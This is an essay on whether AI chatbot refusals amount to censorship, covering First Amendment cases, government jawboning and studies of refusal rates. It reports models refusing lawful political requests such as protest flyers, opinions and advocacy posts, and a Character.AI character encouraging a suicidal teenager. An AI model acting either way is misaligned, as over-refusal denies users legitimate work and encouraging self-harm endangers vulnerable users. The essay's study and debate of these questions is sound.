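In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a lawsuit over a boy's death, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida faced the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. The case concerns a chatbot that answered when it arguably should have stopped, but it also matters for refusals. If a model's words are not speech, it is harder to argue that withholding them is an editorial act.

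The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial, so she had to assume the complaint was true. According to the complaint, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, which declined to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to characters that imitate celebrities, fictional people and therapists. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children of 12 and over.

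Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within months he had withdrawn from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and suggested to one of the characters that he could "come home" to her, and the character encouraged him. He died by suicide shortly afterwards. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

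The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all these claims because Character.AI's output was speech that its users had a right to receive. In her order of 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. Courts have long allowed sellers to assert their customers' rights, and she cited a case in which a beer vendor challenged a law that banned sales to young men but not to young women.

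The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its characters to characters in video games and to people on social media, since the Supreme Court has protected both media, but Conway said it needed to explain how the output was like them. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through things like plot, dialogue and music, and the company had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" do the same. Citing Barrett's opinion in *Moody*, Conway also found Character.AI's output closer to an AI tool that has taken over a decision than to an algorithm carrying out a human one. She was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it wasn't, and the company could have returned later with a better argument.

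Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products, but they sometimes treat an app as one. She allowed the product liability claims to proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages, giving them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programming the characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. In effect, she treated the company as a manufacturer for these claims and left open whether it was also a speaker.

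Free-speech lawyers disliked the order. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Conway began by assuming the output was not expressive and overlooked some of the people whose rights were at stake. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that the ruling "misses the mark". Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found it baffling that anyone should have to explain why words are speech. But he also saw a gap in the defendants' position, because if they were not claiming to be publishers, their role under the First Amendment was unclear. Other judges may well disagree with the order. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts it with a Georgia state ruling which suggested that a chatbot's output could be expressive.

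No higher court resolved the question. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed her case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause for reopening it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The earlier order refusing to dismiss her case is therefore one trial judge's provisional view. The argument continues in other suits. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a widow contesting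 OpenAI's First Amendment defence in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University.

### No model without values

Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models* that no model would simply answer if its maker left it alone, though people who call refusals censorship often imagine one. The three law professors wrote after the controversy over images generated by Google's Gemini, which many critics blamed on an instruction to show diverse people. They argue that calling the instruction a bias requires a neutral baseline from which it departs.

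An internet provider can pass on all data without regard to its content, and a social network can show posts in the order they arrive, so both have a plausible neutral baseline. A search engine has no obvious equivalent, because there is no objective way to rank millions of videos by how cute the cats are, and a search engine that ranked nothing would be useless. A neutral baseline is even harder to define for a generative model, because the number of possible answers is practically infinite and the developer's choices of data, model design, raters and instructions to raters affect all of them.

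Leaving out the diversity instruction would have been another such choice. Suppose that without it, a model draws nearly every doctor as a white man because its training data is less diverse than the medical profession. Adding the instruction might make the pictures more accurate, or push them too far the other way. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare the diversity instruction to one that the software company Databricks reportedly gave its model, which was to answer simple questions briefly and complex ones thoroughly. That instruction also imposes the company's preference, though hardly anyone minds it.

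Doing whatever the user wants doesn't solve the problem either, partly because users want different things. Grimmelmann and colleagues borrow three ideas of political balance from Taylor Sorensen and collaborators. A model could express opinions as often as they occur in the population, take whichever side the user asks for, or set out the range of reasonable views. These approaches can conflict. Someone who wants a fierce speech against immigration will find a survey of perspectives irritating, while someone who wants the survey may think the speech keeps users from encountering opposing views.

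Rozenshtein has since distinguished "strong" from "weak" neutrality. Strong neutrality would require having no perspective at all, which he considers unattainable. A weakly neutral model does not take firm, unsolicited positions on contested social and political issues, or at least makes clear when it does. We can tell an open-minded person from a dogmatic activist even though both have values, and he thinks it reasonable for a government to prefer the open-minded kind of AI for its own use.

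If strong neutrality is impossible, a law that forces a model to answer also imposes values. Suppose a legislature orders chatbots to answer every lawful question about abortion. Someone has to decide whether a list of both sides' arguments counts as an answer, whether the model must write a one-sided speech on request, and whether adding a correction to the speech breaks the law. If nobody does, the developer can comply with a soft refusal. A law requiring only equal treatment would let a developer refuse to discuss abortion at all, which would leave users with less than they had before. Texas's solicitor general described a similar rule for platforms in *Moody*, telling the Supreme Court that a platform could still remove every post about al-Qaeda, but could not remove only posts supporting the group.

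This is a good argument against thinking of a refusal as interference with an otherwise neutral machine, but it doesn't show that all choices are equally good. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that a history tutor fails at its job if it shows racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and that a developer that promises neutrality should design its system accordingly. The more specific the product or the promise, the easier it is to say that the developer got something wrong. A general-purpose chatbot has only the vague job of holding conversations, so its published rules are often the best standard for judging it.

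### How developers justify their rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* justifies restrictions partly by the risk of serious harm and partly by the company's wish to protect itself from legal and reputational damage. Both are reasons a manufacturer would give. On contested subjects, the default is to take an objective point of view and present the significant perspectives fairly, which is closer to a newspaper's policy on impartial reporting.

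Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a professional who serves people of every political persuasion. By default, Claude should give balanced information, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. Anthropic also holds that unhelpful answers have downsides, so a refusal is not automatically the safe option. To test Claude's even-handedness, the company gives it matching requests from opposing political sides and compares the quality of the help. It also counts refusals, because a model that refused both sides could otherwise appear fair.

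This is very close to weak neutrality, but it is still a choice. Someone who believes that one side of the abortion debate is defending a grave injustice may see a balanced answer as a moral failure. Anthropic's reasons make sense for a company that wants customers on both sides, but a campaign group that trained its own model could reasonably decide otherwise.

xAI has had fewer rules than its rivals and places more weight on answering, but that did not make Grok neutral. In his August 2025 article, Rozenshtein mentions its recent tendency to call itself "MechaHitler". He also notes that both xAI and Anthropic post their system prompts online, which lets outsiders see at least some of the choices behind an answer.

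Written rules make the editorial comparison more convincing because they show that people thought about what the model should write and took responsibility for it. They also make it easier to tell when a developer isn't following them. For example, if Anthropic's model writes an essay for one side of a debate but refuses the matching essay for the other, that breaks Anthropic's own rules, so the company can hardly defend the refusal as editorial policy.

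### Where the comparison with an editor fails

In *Garcia*, the company relied on its users' right to receive the output. That right may protect a chatbot's answers from the government, but it is a poor defence for refusals, because they give users less to receive. If a state ordered models to answer more questions, the developer would have to assert its own right to free speech. It could argue that deciding what not to produce is expressive even if no employee writes the output, just as a parade organiser's choice of what to include is expressive even if others make the banners. Courts have not settled whether this argument applies to AI models, and Barrett's doubts suggest that it would be strongest for refusals that follow rules the developer deliberately set.

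A developer could instead defend refusals as product design, without arguing that they are speech. A refusal would then be a product feature, like a speed limit on a scooter, and "censorship" would still be an odd name for it. But governments regulate products all the time, so a legislature may be able to change that feature. A developer who makes this argument concedes much of the government power that defenders of refusals fear. FIRE warns that if courts decide the First Amendment does not protect AI, officials could mandate outputs instead of pressing for them.

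Newspapers can be liable for what they choose to print, and the same reasoning could extend to AI developers. A developer that calls its model's words protected expression when a state wants to change them can't easily treat them as nobody's words when they hurt someone. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold the companies accountable for such harm. Companies also invoke the First Amendment to defend what their systems will produce, not just what they refuse. xAI sued in July 2026 to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which alter pictures to undress people. Masnick, who writes about free-speech law at Techdirt, condemned the tools but thought the law far too broad.

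Even if the editorial defence fully succeeds, it establishes only that the government may not force a developer to answer. Messina counts CBS's cut as censorship even though CBS was free to make it. A person whose chatbot will not explain a medical procedure still lacks the information, even if the developer has a constitutional right not to provide it. The comparison with the ghostwriter is also weaker when thousands of products run on the same model, since a client turned down by one ghostwriter can usually find another.

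Kagan acknowledged in *Moody* that the public needs access to a wide range of views and that a better world would have fewer inequities in people's opportunities to speak. She objected to the government correcting the balance by rewriting what private speakers say, and she named enforcing competition law as one of the measures it could still take.

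## The case that refusals are censorship only when a government is behind them

A third view is that a developer may decide what its model will write, provided the decision is the developer's. If OpenAI decides for its own reasons that ChatGPT won't write flyers attacking heads of state, it has made an editorial or commercial choice, perhaps a timid one. But if it adopts the same rule because an official threatened the company, the official has censored the flyers through OpenAI.

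People who hold this view single out governments because a government can fine or prosecute a company and can press every developer at once. Limiting the term to government pressure also avoids calling every editor a censor, while still covering cases most people would call censorship, such as a newspaper dropping an article after a call from the chief of police.

### Censoring through companies

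Three American law professors developed the theory before AI chatbots existed. Seth Kreimer's 2006 article on censorship by proxy starts from governments' difficulty reaching people who spoke online, many of whom were anonymous or abroad. Every message passes through several companies, and officials can pressure the company least likely to resist. A web host earns almost nothing from any one customer's page but could lose a lot in a dispute with the state, so it tends to take down the page, along with lawful pages that look similar.

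In 2014, Jack Balkin contrasted "old-school" regulation, which punishes speakers, with "new-school" regulation, which works through the companies that own the digital infrastructure. He later described a triangle in which states press companies and companies govern speakers, who have constitutional rights only against the state. Balkin also thinks private rules can do harm, and he wants companies to treat their users fairly even when no official is involved. His work therefore supports the third view's account of government pressure but not its indifference to what companies do alone.

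Derek Bambauer's *Against Jawboning* (2015) examines officials' use of informal threats at the edge of their authority or beyond it. A statute must be passed and published, and courts can review it, but an official can make a phone call without any of these checks. Bambauer argues that the legitimacy of informal pressure should depend on whether the constitution limits what the government could do directly. An official who urges a company to recall a faulty toaster could probably get the same result by regulation, but no American legislature could order the company to stop expressing an opinion.

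AI developers differ from web hosts in that a model's answers carry the company's name. But a developer has little at stake in any single answer. ChatGPT loses almost no customers if it declines to rank presidents, so OpenAI would lose very little by giving way to an official on that question.

### How courts separate persuasion from coercion

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that listed books and magazines it thought bad for young people. The commission could not ban anything, but it wrote to a distributor, pointing out its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity and mentioning that the local police had the lists. A police officer then visited to check how the distributor had responded. The distributor stopped circulating the books because it feared a court case. The commission argued that it had only given advice, but the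 Court concluded from its authority, the wording of its notices and the distributor's reaction that the distributor had not complied voluntarily.

The Supreme Court returned to the question in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York department that regulates insurers. Some insurers sold policies through the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, and some of those policies broke state law. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of the insurer Lloyd's privately in February 2018, soon after a gunman had murdered 17 people at a school in Florida. She raised technical breaches across the whole market and said she would be less interested in those unrelated to the NRA if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. She later wrote to the insurers and financial institutions she supervised, encouraging them to consider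 the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

All nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may condemn a view forcefully and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not use state power to punish or suppress it. A plaintiff has to describe conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Lower courts commonly consider four factors:

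- the official's word choice and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

No single factor is decisive, and Sotomayor called the factors "just helpful guideposts". She also wrote that an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them, and that Vullo could not excuse her conduct by pointing out that the insurance programmes really were illegal.

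Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed but warned against treating all coercion as censorship, because governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law. She wanted courts to ask how the coercion affected someone's speech. The effect is obvious when an official makes a bookseller or billboard company drop a message. It is less obvious when an official makes an insurer drop a customer, and she thought the law on retaliation might fit that case better. Pressure on a developer to change what its model writes resembles pressure on the bookseller.

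The NRA's victory did not bring it damages from Vullo. In July 2025 the appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages claims unless they violated clearly established law. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) quotes the court's reason, a "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against a third party and infringing the NRA's rights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

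### Why Murthy's plaintiffs lost

A person whose speech is removed must also link the removal to a government official. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024, Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies over platforms' moderation of posts about Covid-19 and elections. White House staff had pushed Facebook and other platforms to remove vaccine misinformation, sometimes angrily, and White House spokespeople had raised the possibility of changing the laws that protect the companies. A trial judge ordered the officials to stop, and an appeals court largely agreed.

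The Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It did not decide whether anyone had been coerced. The plaintiffs wanted an order governing future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their speech because of something a defendant did. Justice Barrett wrote that past restrictions could help them only if they showed that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed a particular plaintiff's speech on it.

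Most of the evidence failed at one of these steps. Two of the doctors who sued complained of restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn but relied on what Facebook had told the White House. Nothing in the record showed that White House officials had ever communicated with LinkedIn. The states complained that Facebook had demoted a Louisiana legislator's post, but never said when. The platforms had begun restricting such material before the officials got involved, and they sometimes told the White House that a post broke no rule. Barrett concluded that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement.

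Two other parts of the ruling matter for AI. Some plaintiffs argued that platforms were still applying rules they had adopted under pressure. Barrett answered that the platforms were free to keep those rules once the pressure stopped, so an order against the officials probably would not change anything. Others claimed a right to hear other people's speech on social media. She accepted that listeners have First Amendment rights but required them to have a "concrete, specific connection" to the speaker, since otherwise any user could sue over anyone else's censorship.

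### Later cases

Most jawboning suits fail, as the long list of earlier cases on Eric Goldman's legal blog suggests, but the plaintiffs in one Illinois case, *Rosado v. Bondi*, have had more success. The case concerns a Facebook group and an iPhone app called Eyes Up, which people used to share sightings and videos of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. In April 2026, a federal judge found that Pam Bondi, then attorney general, and Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had probably violated the First Amendment by getting Facebook and Apple to remove them (Goldman, 2026, *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*).

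The judge could trace the removals to the officials because Facebook and Apple had previously reviewed the material and allowed it, they removed it immediately after the government contacted them, and Bondi and Noem publicly took credit. Bondi told Fox News that her department had reached out to Apple "demanding" the removal of another ICE-tracking app. Goldman considers the evidence unusually clear, because officials do not normally boast about such things. But the judge could not make Facebook or Apple restore anything, since that remained their own editorial decision.

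*Murthy* ended in a settlement. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department accepted a court order barring the surgeon general and two federal agencies from coercing social media companies to remove content. According to Particle News' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*, the order lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs' accounts on five platforms, none of which is a chatbot. Agencies may still tell a platform that a post is wrong if they make no threat.

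### Andrew Bailey's letters

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The group MRC Free Speech America had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and three put Donald Trump last. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) called this a distortion of fact and cited Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, his Jewish relatives, and the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states.

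Bailey wanted four things from Microsoft:

- an answer on whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour anyone because of political affiliation or policy positions
- an answer on whether it had reason to believe they did so in practice
- all documents on using the AI system to suppress or down-rank any "input" in order to produce a deliberately curated response
- all documents on the reasoning, training data, weighting or design behind the unfavourable ranking of Trump.

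The third demand could cover much of the paperwork behind any language model, because developers build these models by choosing and weighting data.

The letter listed Microsoft's Copilot among the three chatbots that put Trump last, but the Missouri Attorney General's Office press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, listed ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. If the press release was right, Bailey threatened Microsoft over a ranking that Copilot never produced. One of the six chatbots had refused to answer, and neither document identified it.

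Bailey had the authority to investigate the companies and take them to court, though he was not their main regulator in the way Vullo was for insurers. He wrote that their activities fell "squarely" under the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a consumer protection law against false advertising and deception.

The letter asked for "voluntary compliance", but the press release called it a "formal demand letter" and promised to "aggressively push back" against censorship of the president. The Rhode Island commission had also described its notices as advice.

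Bailey's office suggested that the chatbots "may very well violate Missouri law", and in the letter he said Microsoft could lose a federal "safe harbor" from liability. A state attorney general cannot repeal a federal immunity, but he can argue in court that it doesn't apply.

How the companies perceived the letters is the hardest factor to assess. Lloyd's gave Vullo what she wanted, and Apple removed Eyes Up. But Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment on the letters or didn't reply. That could mean fear, indifference or a lawyer's advice. This uncertainty probably would not defeat a claim by one of the companies, since the test in *Vullo* depends on how a reasonable recipient could understand the letters.

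A defender of Bailey could answer that he asked for documents and never told anyone to change a ranking. States may investigate false advertising, including by a company that secretly rigged its model while selling it as neutral. But the only deception Bailey identified was a set of answers he disliked, which were opinions. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* notes that chatbots had cited the word "shylock" and the far-right activist Nick Fuentes. Someone who gives more weight to the embassy move will rank Trump higher, and there is no factual way to decide which matters more.

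Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not let him threaten an investigation to change how chatbots rank a president. Kazaryan and Haek of The Future of Free Speech also described the letters as jawboning, and noted that Bailey's name headed the complaint against the Biden administration for the same practice. A company that sued would have had a strong case under the *Vullo* factors.

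None is known to have done so. According to FIRE, Bailey filed no lawsuit either, and he has since left office. FIRE is certain that the letters put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its outputs, but offers no evidence that OpenAI did so. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that winning in court is often not the aim. Internal emails can embarrass a company, and one that prefers to appease politicians may give in to a demand it could defeat.

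Companies may now have a better chance of challenging formal demands early. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor records from First Choice, a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, in what Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* describes as a consumer protection investigation. According to Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, the Supreme Court held unanimously in April 2026 that the subpoena injured First Choice before any court had enforced it, because it would deter donors. In *The Supreme Court Just Gave Subpoena Targets More Options*, the law firm King & Spalding expects the ruling to help companies that receive other investigative demands. Bailey's letters, however, were only requests. An AI developer also has no donors to lose, so it would have to show that a demand for its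 training records burdened its speech in some other way.

### Why a model's refusal is harder to trace

Suppose one of the four companies had responded to Bailey by training its model to decline to rank presidents. That would have been an easy way to end the argument and could have looked even-handed. A user who later asked for the ranking would have received a polite refusal with no sign of Missouri's involvement.

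A deleted post leaves evidence that it existed, who wrote it and when it was removed, often with a notice naming the rule it broke. In *Rosado*, the judge could compare what Facebook and Apple allowed before and after the government contacted them. A refusal removes no existing text, and because a model's outputs vary at random, it may answer a question one day and decline it the next. To show that the model's behavior had changed, someone would need to have asked both the old and new versions the same question many times.

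Even a clear change between model versions would not show what caused it. A new model may differ from the last in its training data, raters, written principles and filters at once, and any of these can produce a refusal. The developer will usually also have commercial reasons for caution, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost partly because the platforms had independent motives of this kind. An instruction in a system prompt is easier to trace, because somebody added it on a particular day, but most users never see it.

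It is also unclear who could sue. The developer has the strongest claim but also the most to lose by suing. A user who wants to read the model's answer is a listener, and *Murthy* requires a listener to have a specific connection to a speaker. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is anyone's speech. The user who was refused the flyer has a better claim, because the flyer would have been the user's own message, but would still have to prove that an official caused the refusal. If the developer chose to keep the rule after the official backed off, an order against the official would not make the model write the flyer.

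Public records have not shown whether governments influence chatbots' answers. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) describes freedom of information requests that the Oversight Board sent to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. The Board asked, among other things, whether the agencies had told AI companies to produce or withhold particular information or to reflect particular opinions. No agency supplied the information the Board wanted. Many replied that they had no such information or no relevant policy. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding it, and India's Election Commission cited commercial confidence and trade secrets.

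These answers don't show that governments are secretly rewriting chatbots, since an agency that never contacted a developer would have nothing to disclose. But the companies' reports do little to show whether it happens. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on government requests for users' prompts and the models' responses, but Asare-Kyei found almost nothing on the substance of their dealings with governments. OpenAI has a policy on requests to remove or restrict content and says it may inform the user, which suits a request about one account better than one that changes the model for everyone. FIRE proposes a law that would make US federal officials disclose their communications with such services about moderating content. Users would learn the date and the official's name, which the *Murthy* plaintiffs often lacked.

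### Pressure without a threat

The legal test is narrower than the idea behind it. A developer may restrict its model because it has watched what happened to a competitor, or because it expects the next administration to be hostile. No official has threatened the developer, so nobody has broken the rule in *Vullo*. Yet the government's power explains the refusal just as it would if an official had made a threat. Anyone who calls refusals censorship only when a government is behind them has to decide whether this kind of fear counts. Counting it would make many cautious business decisions censorship, but excluding it would let a government with a frightening enough reputation suppress speech without being responsible for it.

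The flyer against the King of Thailand raises a similar difficulty. If Thai law has reduced the amount of criticism of the king in the training data, a state has shaped the model without contacting the developer, and perhaps without knowing it. Suzor would call that censorship by proxy. Under Kreimer's original idea, in which officials enlist a company to control speech, it would be more natural to say that Thailand censored its own writers and the model was trained on what remained.

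### What the three positions need to know

Some of the disagreement would survive any amount of evidence, because the three sides define censorship differently. Much of it, however, depends on facts.

The three views differ on how much it matters if refusals favour a political side. Critics who call every unjustified refusal censorship would object to even-handed refusals too, but they consider slanted ones more serious. Those who see refusals as editorial choices can accept a slant unless the company promised balance. For those who call refusals censorship only when a government is behind them, a slant matters mainly as possible evidence of government pressure. A shift in favour of the governing party soon after officials complain suggests such pressure, while a slant that has stayed the same for years probably has other causes.

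On the third view, whether a refusal is censorship depends on whether officials caused it. Their role also matters to the editorial view, because a developer that gives in to a threat can't plausibly claim to have used its own judgement. Officials can apply pressure in other ways besides threatening letters, such as by attaching conditions to the models they buy.

Refusals that begin with a card network, an app store or the fear of a lawsuit are harder to classify. The companies involved are private, so the third view treats their demands as business decisions unless an official pushed them, as Bondi pushed Apple. Liability does come from the state, through legislatures and courts, but a general negligence law does not target any opinion. Balkin would still attribute the over-caution it causes to speech regulation, but that over-caution would not meet the test in *Vullo*, because nobody has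 made a threat in order to suppress a view.

All three positions depend partly on whether users can notice a restriction and go elsewhere. If they can, critics of a cautious chatbot have less to complain about. But users who mistake a diluted answer for a full one have no reason to look for another chatbot, whoever wrote the rule.

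## What Western models refuse, and whether they favour a side

How often a Western model refuses a lawful political request depends largely on what the user wants to do with the text. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models nearly always explained the arguments on a controversial subject. They were less likely to write a social media post for one side, and some refused many requests for protest flyers against authoritarian rulers.

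### Arguments and advocacy

Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent the same 64 prompts to eight models. The subjects included reparations for racism in the United States, transgender athletes, Marine Le Pen's ban from the French presidential election and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. In 24 prompts they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in the other 40 for a Facebook post promoting one. They accepted a post that came with counterarguments, but counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal.

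All six Western models supplied the arguments every time, so they refused only requests for Facebook posts. Grok 4 wrote all 40 posts, Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral's Medium 3.1 each wrote 93 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 85 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 68 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 58 per cent.

Even that was a large change for Anthropic, whose model wrote none of the posts in the February 2024 trial. Across both kinds of prompt, acceptance rose from 36 to 73 per cent for Anthropic, from 46 to 91 per cent for Google and from 71 to 80 per cent for OpenAI. The later test used more prompts, so the comparison is not exact, but a different mix of questions is unlikely to explain increases as large as Anthropic's and Google's. The researchers submitted each prompt only once, in English.

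Refusals are rarer still when models are asked only to repeat a text. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and told models to repeat them. They reran the requests every two weeks to see whether refusals changed. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the pages and the newer GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American politicians, with Joe Biden first, Donald Trump second and Kamala Harris third, which is not an obviously partisan list.

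These tests suggest that Western developers restrict persuasion more than information. Models will explain what opponents of reparations believe, but some may refuse to help a user campaign against reparations.

### Flyers against presidents and kings

In March 2026, Oversight Board researchers tested how models handle political criticism by sending seven prompts to ten models from six providers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Two prompts asked for criticism, one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The other two asked for an argument justifying violence and for a violent limerick.

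The researchers used each prompt for ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which the Board calls restrictive, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, which it calls permissive, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The four targets in each place were an office such as the presidency, a named person, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. The researchers made every request five times. Some requests failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. Automatic classifiers sorted these into refusals and compliance, and agreed with human reviewers on 97 per cent of a separate sample.

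On average the models refused 14 per cent of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive places and 34 per cent of those about restrictive ones. After accounting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 27), but even the low end is a substantial difference.

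The average conceals a wide spread. The Board's text gives these refusal rates for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

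GPT-5.2 was about equally cautious everywhere, which fits a general reluctance to write political attacks. It showed no sign of shielding repressive governments, though a critic of all refusals would still object that it refused nearly a quarter of requests to criticise democracies. Google's two models behaved quite differently. A company rule against criticising authoritarian rulers would probably have affected Gemini 3 Flash as well as Gemini 3 Pro, so the cause is more likely to be something in how the particular model was made.

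The results for individual leaders also make it doubtful that the models were simply following foreign law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the King of Thailand, and wrote all five against Donald Trump and King Charles. But Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, although Turkey was in the restrictive group, and refused every flyer against the King of Cambodia. When Gemini refused flyers about the Thai and Cambodian kings, it usually mentioned laws against insulting the monarch, so it may have learned to associate such laws with monarchies.

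### The Taiwan anomaly

Taiwan is a democracy that does not punish criticism of its leaders, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. The gap between Taiwan and the other permissive places was widest in Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write four of five flyers against President Lai Ching-te, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five.

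The models have probably learned that Taiwan is a sensitive subject, and so treat an ordinary protest against its president as cautiously as a dispute over its sovereignty. Taiwanese law cannot explain this caution, and neither can deference to Beijing, which regards Lai as a separatist and would presumably welcome the flyers.

Some Western models give plain answers about sovereignty itself. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in Chinese and English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so the test measures agreement with one side of the dispute. GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages, and Gemini 3 Pro passed ten in English and nine in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either language. DeepSeek's chat model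 passed one in English and five in Chinese, which Ko takes as a sign of propaganda aimed at foreigners, but ten questions are far too few to support that conclusion.

### Opinions, and the limits of the test

When the Board asked for opinions, the models refused 41 per cent of the time for both permissive and restrictive places. They refused requests involving violence 94 per cent of the time for permissive places and 92 per cent for restrictive ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash usually declined to give opinions, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost never did. The Board thinks developers probably chose these behaviours. Anthropic, for instance, says it trains Claude to be even-handed, and xAI says it aims to maximise user control.

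When models did give opinions, they were more likely to say that the user should support a permissive government than a restrictive one, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive one. Their reasoning helps explain this combination. Of the responses that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 per cent mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for permissive countries. Llama 4 Maverick's refusals protected governments that it otherwise judged harshly. It refused to write any flyer against Xi, but whenever it answered the question about supporting a restrictive government, it said no, nearly always citing human rights.

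The design has a weakness, because the countries that punish criticism are also those where protesting is dangerous. A model trained to protect protesters' safety would therefore produce much the same figures as one that had learned to apply those countries' laws. Concern for safety would be misplaced when the user is in Brisbane, but it is a different reason for refusing than deference to foreign law. Testing countries where protest is dangerous but criticism is legal, or the reverse, might separate the two.

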